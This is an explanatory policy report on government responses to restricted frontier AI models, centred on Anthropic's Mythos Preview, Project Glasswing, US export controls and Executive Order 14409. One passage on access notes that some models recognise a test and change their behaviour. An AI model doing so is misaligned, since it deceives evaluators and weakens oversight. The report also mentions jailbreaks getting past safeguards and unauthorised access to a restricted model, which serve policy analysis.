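# How governments have responded to restricted frontier AI models

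## Restricted models and the powers governments have over them

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A restricted model is one that its developer or a government limits to selected users because of what it can do. Developers have usually offered frontier models to anyone willing to pay, but in April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to organisations it had picked. Since then, governments have had to decide whether to let companies choose who gets access, and what law would let them intervene. Their options depend first on who holds the model.

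### Hosted models and open weights

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers under its control, and users send requests through a chat application or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download.

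A developer can withdraw a model only if it is hosted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which now has over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but copies already downloaded would still work. Hosting also lets a developer check who its customers are and watch for misuse. Anyone with a downloaded copy can switch off the filters and retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

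Withdrawal has limits even for hosted models, because somebody may steal the weights and open-weight models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. It put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, and Casper and colleagues cite a lag of six to twelve months. If that gap holds, restricting a hosted model only delays general access to its abilities. Both estimates rest on general measures of capability, so the lag in hacking skill could be shorter or longer.

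### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, a developer keeps a model for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. A developer can also give access to trusted partners, which are vetted organisations chosen to use a restricted model before others or instead of them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. A more open option is public release with safeguards, as with Anthropic's Fable 5. Its guardrails blocked help with building frontier language models, among other things, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. At the open end, a developer publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

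One model can sit at several of these points at once. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit high-risk hacking uses in their public models and offer less limited versions to vetted security professionals. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits an access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model (its outputs, weights or training data), which style of use (such as asking questions or retraining), and which group of people. The split matters because users need different kinds of access. A bank looking for security flaws in its own software can work with a model's answers, but a government tester may need the model's raw reasoning and internal representations, because some models recognise a test and change their behaviour. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at the British defence institute's May 2026 meeting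 raised this problem.

Most early writing on release assumed that developers make the decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises that assumption and proposes that regulators control the tiers of access instead.

### Why withholding a model has a cost

Repairing a flaw in a program requires finding it first, and an attacker who wants to break in does the same search. A model that can analyze code well and keep testing for possible flaws helps both, which is why this ability is called dual-use.

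*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares thirteen large organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, each adding about 36 a month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share therefore probably fell because defenders found many more flaws that attackers did not exploit, rather than because attacks fell.

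These results give some support to restriction, since attackers presumably had no access to the model while the defenders were at work, but they are little evidence of what would have happened after a general release. Restriction also left the excluded firms and independent researchers without a tool that found twice as many flaws. Independent researchers earn part of their living from the bounties that companies pay for bug reports. Researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other vendors' software. Mosk's estimates are somewhat uncertain because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. The data also don't show whether users installed the patches.

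*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a state whose adversaries attack with frontier models, while its own defenders have lost access to them, is in the same position as an under-resourced organisation running old systems. A second problem is lost warning time. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before small businesses and local governments have any chance to prepare. Secrecy alone does not close that gap, because somebody still has to use the time to warn people and fix things.

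### The instruments

Governments have seven main instruments for changing who can use a model. The table describes them mostly as they work in the United States, where most of the restricted models come from.

| Instrument | Who can invoke it | Does it bind the developer? | Can the developer challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Any official | No | There is no legal act to challenge |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a developer together | Only within its terms; the developer can usually leave | Rarely necessary, since the developer can decline |
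| Procurement condition | The president or a purchasing agency | Only if the developer wants government business | Yes, though courts give the president wide room |
| Export control | The Commerce Department | Yes, at once | Only on narrow grounds |
| Statutory duty | A legislature creates it; a regulator enforces it | Yes, if the developer falls under the statute | Yes, in court |
| Licence | A regulator, once a legislature has set up the scheme | Yes; no release without approval | Usually, by appeal against a refusal |
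| Court order | A judge, after an agency or private party sues | Yes, if the developer is a party | Yes, by appeal |

Officials can make a request easily, and it can take effect within hours. Whether a company feels free to refuse depends on what the government could do next. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* describes that sequence as effectively a licensing system. The think tank criticizes the administration, but its point about leverage would hold under any president.

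Voluntary agreements are more durable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US standards institute NIST access to major new models before and after release. Testing by a government or outside body before a model's release is called pre-release review. The agreements covered only some frontier developers and did not require anyone to make the test findings public.

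Procurement conditions rely on the government's purchasing power. A federal procurement statute lets the president attach conditions to contracts, and courts require only a reasonably close link to economical and efficient purchasing, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI. President Trump used this kind of condition in July 2025, when he directed agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". A developer can avoid these conditions by giving up federal business.

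Export control is the quickest of the binding instruments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to some or all countries. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. BIS sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The rules also cover "deemed exports", so giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS applied export controls to two hosted Anthropic models in June 2026, although, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, it is doubtful that answering a user's prompt "releases" any technology. The rules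 generally exempt software that is already public, which presumably includes published weights, so export control mainly affects models that a developer could withdraw anyway and has little effect on those that nobody can recall.

Export controls are also hard to challenge in court. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section on export controls exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on rulemaking and judicial review. A challenger can still argue that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they restrained speech in advance. But a case takes time, and Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, dropped its suit over the June 2026 order once access to the models returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm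 that represented it.

A statutory duty applies to every developer that meets its definition, so the definition is the part most worth contesting. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the duty's value depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws.

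Presidents sometimes try to impose new duties under old statutes, most often the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Lawyers disagree about how much the Act allows. Ball and Frazier doubt that it lets the government compel a developer to hand over a model. The 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI considered a milder demand, that developers report on their models. It found the main public arguments against this demand legally weak, but acknowledged that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual.

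There is less dispute about licensing. The memo's short answer is that existing powers could not support a comprehensive licensing scheme. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from the events of June 2026, arguing that Congress has to supply the standards and the process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off.

Courts mostly act after the event, when somebody has sued. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices, including those that are only likely to cause harm. Its data-security cases mostly ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, and in a few the company had to delete models built on illegally collected data. The agency could in theory use the same method, one company at a time, against companies that release frontier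 models carelessly, but it has little experience with national security.

### Improvised decisions and standing rules

Governments tend to use these instruments after a capability shock such as Mythos Preview, meaning a sudden public demonstration that AI can do something dangerous that officials had not planned for. They usually start with an ad hoc access arrangement, in which they decide case by case who may use a model and publish no general criteria. The alternative is a standing framework, a set of rules fixed in advance that specify which models are covered, who decides, on what evidence, and how decisions are reviewed.

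Improvisation has some advantages, since nobody can write a precise rule for an ability that nobody foresaw, and making a phone call is faster than passing a law. But neither a developer nor a foreign government that depends on the model can tell what will happen to the next one. Participants at the RUSI meeting found access arrangements fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no agreed definition of access or of risk.

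A government's policy is coherent if comparable models get the same treatment and its agencies and rules do not contradict each other. Standing rules do not guarantee coherence. For example, a statute that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less.

### US federal policy before April 2026

The United States briefly had the beginnings of a standing framework under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Relying on the Defense Production Act, the order told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). Those tests were to include the discovery of software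 vulnerabilities. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order gave the government no power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and three days later directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That May, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have created an export-control category for model weights. Further orders sought to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Voluntary testing continued at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no general federal rule required developers to tell the government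 what a new model could do.

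## Claude Mythos Preview: a company chooses who gets access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model generally. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking skill to its broad ability to write and reason about code.

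Anthropic described three of the model's findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

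### A jump in exploiting flaws

These examples came from Anthropic, which had an interest in choosing impressive ones. The fullest outside check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an 11 June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both and a model can improve at one without the other.

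To measure skill at exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted models on it by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Commentators who had called the two models equal were relying partly on tests of an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's testers at AISI, also found a step up over earlier models.

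The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million worth of use of the model, so the rise could reflect more searching rather than a better tool. More searching could also explain the doubling of disclosures that Mosk measured among firms with early access. One case suggests a small gain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

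This pattern supports restriction more than it might seem to, because an intruder needs a working attack, while a defender can often fix a flaw without building one. A working attack does, however, prove that the flaw is real. Epoch AI concluded that wide availability would probably have forced defenders to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### How Project Glasswing worked

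Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing and selected the members itself. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it said it chose because they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing programme. The announcement did not describe a way for anyone else to apply.

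Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and testing their own systems, and to share what they learned as far as they could. The free credits covered early use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic published first results on 22 May in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, reporting that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Repair was much slower, at least in open-source software, where maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about. Many of the reports were recent, and the count probably missed some fixes, but several maintainers were short of people and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

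In late April, Anthropic tried to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed this, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 29 April that AFP summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. The president's AI adviser David Sacks and others believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. In a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that compute was a constraint and described its talks with the government about new members as collaborative.

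On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had objected to five weeks earlier. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, but does not explain what had changed since the objection. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

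The criteria were somewhat clearer this time. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Because that figure applied only to most partners, it could not have been an entry threshold. Anthropic declined to name the new participants (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026), so outsiders could not compare the list with the criteria. About 200 organisations now had the model, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind.

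### Unauthorised users

A handful of users in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without authorization on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in partly through that connection. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity reached beyond the contractor's systems.

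The group reportedly stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid being noticed. That limited the harm, but it was the users' decision. They also seem to have had only hosted access, not the model's weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off.

David Lindner, a security chief interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said the leak was bound to happen. He reasoned that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that every new member made a leak more likely. The weak point in this case was a contractor, not a partner, so the incident does not directly support his point about numbers, though his argument is stronger for 200 organisations than for 50. Lindner also inferred that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was how easy this break-in was.

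### OpenAI opens the model and checks the user

In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for defensive security work, and widened access to thousands of developers. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts this with Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's main restriction is its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks who users are and then relaxes the model's safeguards for those it approves.

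OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) sets out three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 has the standard safeguards. Approved defenders get a version that refuses less often when they analyse malware, look for vulnerabilities or check patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, is the most permissive and comes with stricter vetting and monitoring. In OpenAI's example, which used a flaw that was already public, the default model declined to write a working attack, the version for approved defenders wrote one, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live target. OpenAI said it would continue to block requests such as credential theft or attacks on other people's systems, even for approved users.

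OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The public GPT-5.5 therefore already has most of the ability, and a jailbreak could unlock some of it. An outsider had to get hold of an account before they could try this with Mythos Preview. However, a small software company unknown to Anthropic could apply to OpenAI's programme.

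It is unclear whether the two models differed enough to justify such different treatment. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos, and Mythos did slightly better on one major test. Epoch AI later found a wider gap in exploitation. The two companies had made separate judgements about the risk, and no public body had compared them.

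### The first government reactions

Officials in several countries reacted within days. These are some of the main steps in the United States, Britain, Singapore, India and Australia up to mid-May:

- 7 April, United States: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).
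- 15 April, Britain: Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from the technology secretary and the security minister, asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level and get basic security certification.
- 15 April, Singapore: The Cyber Security Agency published an advisory, mentioned in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears* (2026). The central bank sent one to financial institutions on 17 April, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026).
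- 17 April, United States: White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while the administration was seeking wider access to the model. The White House called the meeting productive, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).
- 21 April, Britain: Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote for the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services, telling them to assess the risks from frontier models under their existing security duties.
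- 23 April, India: Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met bank chiefs and central bank officials, a meeting that Surabhi (2026), in *Mythos impact*, ties to worries about the model. She called the threat unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026).
- 30 April, Australia: APRA, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, named Mythos in a call for better management of AI risks.
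- 5 May, India: The securities regulator SEBI issued a circular on AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, with Mythos as its example.
- Early May, Singapore: The central bank met the chief executives of major financial institutions, and the Cyber Security Agency urged owners of critical systems to commission board-level reviews, as Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, reported.
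- 8 May, Australia: ASIC, the securities regulator, told the firms it licenses to strengthen their defences urgently.
- 15 May, Britain: The FCA, which regulates financial firms, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on what firms should do about frontier AI.

None of these steps restricted what Anthropic could do with the model. Apart from the talks with Amodei, they were aimed at the likely victims of an attack. Most were meetings or advice that a company could ignore without breaking any rule.

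The regulators' letters had more force because Ofcom, APRA and the FCA were reminding firms of duties that already bound them. In its letter, APRA (2026) also threatened enforcement against firms that failed to control AI risks. But APRA proposed no additional requirements for the time being, and the British authorities said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) still treats the British statement as a signal of how the FCA will interpret its existing rules, which could matter to a bank that later has to explain a breach. The letters alone may not have led firms to do enough, since ASIC and APRA later jointly warned them to turn awareness into action.

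SEBI's circular comes closest to an act with legal force. It invokes the regulator's statutory power to protect investors and regulate securities markets, according to IndiaLaw's *Fortifying the Digital Frontier*. SEBI also set up a task force of exchanges and other market institutions to coordinate the response, ThePrint reported. But SEBI lists the document under advisories, not circulars, on its *Cyber Suraksha* website, and its authority covers Indian market participants, not an American AI developer.

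Only the White House is known to have pressed Anthropic over the size of the group with access. It objected privately, and the press described this as a disagreement rather than an order. Executive Order 14409 followed in June.

### Was Anthropic the right one to choose?

There is a good case for leaving the first decision about access to the developer. By early April, Anthropic's staff had watched the model work for weeks. They knew which programs contained the flaws and who maintained those programs, and they could open accounts for the maintainers at once. A government agency would have needed most of this information from Anthropic before drawing up a list. Access was uneven even within the US government. The National Security Agency and CAISI reportedly had the model by 22 April, but the Treasury was still seeking it, two weeks after its secretary had warned the banks, according to SiliconANGLE.

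The results mostly support the claim about speed. Partners found thousands of serious flaws before any government had a procedure for choosing partners. In open-source software, though, a shortage of people to check and fix flaws caused more delay than limited access to the model did. A slower selection process might therefore have done less harm there than Anthropic's figures for discovery suggest. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called on policymakers to act urgently, and this evidence suggests that helping maintainers was at least as urgent as giving governments a say over the partner list.

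The claim about technical knowledge holds up for the model's capabilities, since Epoch AI and the British testers both confirmed that the model was a real advance. The claim is weaker for security, because Anthropic understood what Mythos Preview could do but still lost control of who was using it on the first day.

Accountability is the larger problem. Deciding which hospitals, banks and power companies get protection first is close to a public function, and people normally expect to be able to question whoever performs it. Singapore's members of parliament asked their government on 5 May whether it had access to models like Mythos. They had no comparable way to ask Anthropic why a particular Singaporean bank had or hadn't been given access. Other governments that requested access had the same problem.

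Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its partners would become paying customers once the credits ran out, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, also offered the model to participants through their cloud services. Any sensible list would have included those three companies, because much of the world runs on their software, so their selection does not show favouritism. But outsiders could not judge whether the 150 organisations that joined in June also belonged on the list.

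Government involvement did little to fix this in the spring. The public learned of the White House's objection from anonymous officials, and the White House published no reasons for objecting or for apparently withdrawing the objection. A company left out because of the objection would have had no more to appeal against than one that Anthropic had turned down on its own.

Published criteria and an open application process would have addressed part of the complaint, and OpenAI's programme had some of both. Anthropic moved in that direction on 6 October, when it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. It said that Glasswing members would move into one of these levels. Anthropic still runs the programme, although in April it suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

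## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished review framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release and work with officials to choose the first outside users. It is the closest the United States has come to a standing framework since Trump revoked Biden's order. The test that determines which models qualify is classified, and the White House has kept the review procedure private.

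### The shelved draft

The push for an order seems to have come mainly from inside the administration. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held one meeting with technology and security companies and another with trade groups on the risks of models like Mythos Preview. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

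This was a sharp change for an administration that had spent its first year removing Biden's AI rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes it to panic over Mythos and the prospect of more models like it. The article says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos and Chinese developers were racing to catch up. Policy towards Anthropic was already inconsistent. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier, effectively blacklisting it, but the White House was now drafting guidance to let agencies get around that label.

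Some officials publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the draft order was milder. It would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then abruptly cancelled. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China.

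The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the May draft, but it cut the wait from 90 days to 30. That was a real concession, since leading developers release new models every few weeks or months and a 90-day wait could last longer than the time between two releases. But nothing in the May draft would have let the government block a model, so Trump's objection makes most sense as a worry about what a voluntary process might become.

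### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, which is the part that deals with frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to design a review process. They were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. In the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has four steps:

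1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.
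3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. Biden's order had a separate threshold for biological models.

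Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about which hacking abilities matter. But the order lists the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, among those consulted on the design of the process, not among those the NSA director consults when deciding. CAISI, which is part of NIST, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models qualify.

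Under the order, the 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) described it as 30 days before publication. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so the total wait could be much longer than 30 days. It could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer could offer a week. The order does not require the government to test the model during this time or bar it from using the model for its own operations. It leaves any limits on use to the framework that the agencies were to write.

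The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the two purposes in the fourth step. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get covered models "where appropriate", which gives some idea of its priorities. A company that the agencies turn down cannot appeal, and under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that disputes a designation cannot appeal either, although it can decline to take part.

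The order also gives nobody the power to stop a release. If government testers found in the third week that a model could shut down hospital networks, officials could ask the developer to wait, but they could not use the order to require it. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

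### Voluntary on paper

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* defended the voluntary terms. It contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down" approach and argued that government should work with the companies leading the field instead of stifling them. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasised the "early look" that officials would get at powerful models. There was also a practical argument for a voluntary programme, which Trump could start without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Law & AI had concluded in 2024 that existing statutes could not support a comprehensive licensing scheme.

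The largest developers cooperated that summer. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But both examples came after the export-control order against Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do without that threat.

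Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" that could give officials more ways to control AI development, including the content of models. Lennett quotes both. Although they disagree about how much government control is desirable, Sanders was right that the text compels nothing, and Thierer was right that officials have other ways to apply pressure. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicted that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Such pressure is also hard to challenge, because a company that gives in has formally volunteered.

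### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order is mostly about finding and fixing flaws. It required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would avoid duplicating each other's searches for vulnerabilities, confirm what they found and decide which patches to prioritize. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports.

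This part of the order addresses the backlog of unfixed flaws that slowed Project Glasswing. Better coordination could spare open-source maintainers duplicate reports, but it does not provide people to write patches. The legal arrangements also looked fragile. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the secrecy of these programmes, notes that the White House named no participants, terms or legal authority for GOLD EAGLE. Companies' willingness to share information depended on liability protections in a 2015 law that was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

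### The August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. The seven-page document is dated 31 July, and an unnamed White House official confirmed to reporters on 3 August that it was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported the next day that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

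On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, and told them it would not be published. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that companies that were not invited still did not know what the framework said, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so they were working largely from memory.

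Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people at these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense, since tests of an early version may reveal little about the one customers will use.

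The reported definition differs from the one in the order, which covers models above a cyber threshold. The framework appears broader, because it refers to national security risks in general, but also narrower, because it leaves out open models. One person familiar with it said the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That may be enough for the three or four largest developers, which talk to officials regularly, but a smaller company with an unusually capable model would have to guess whether it was covered.

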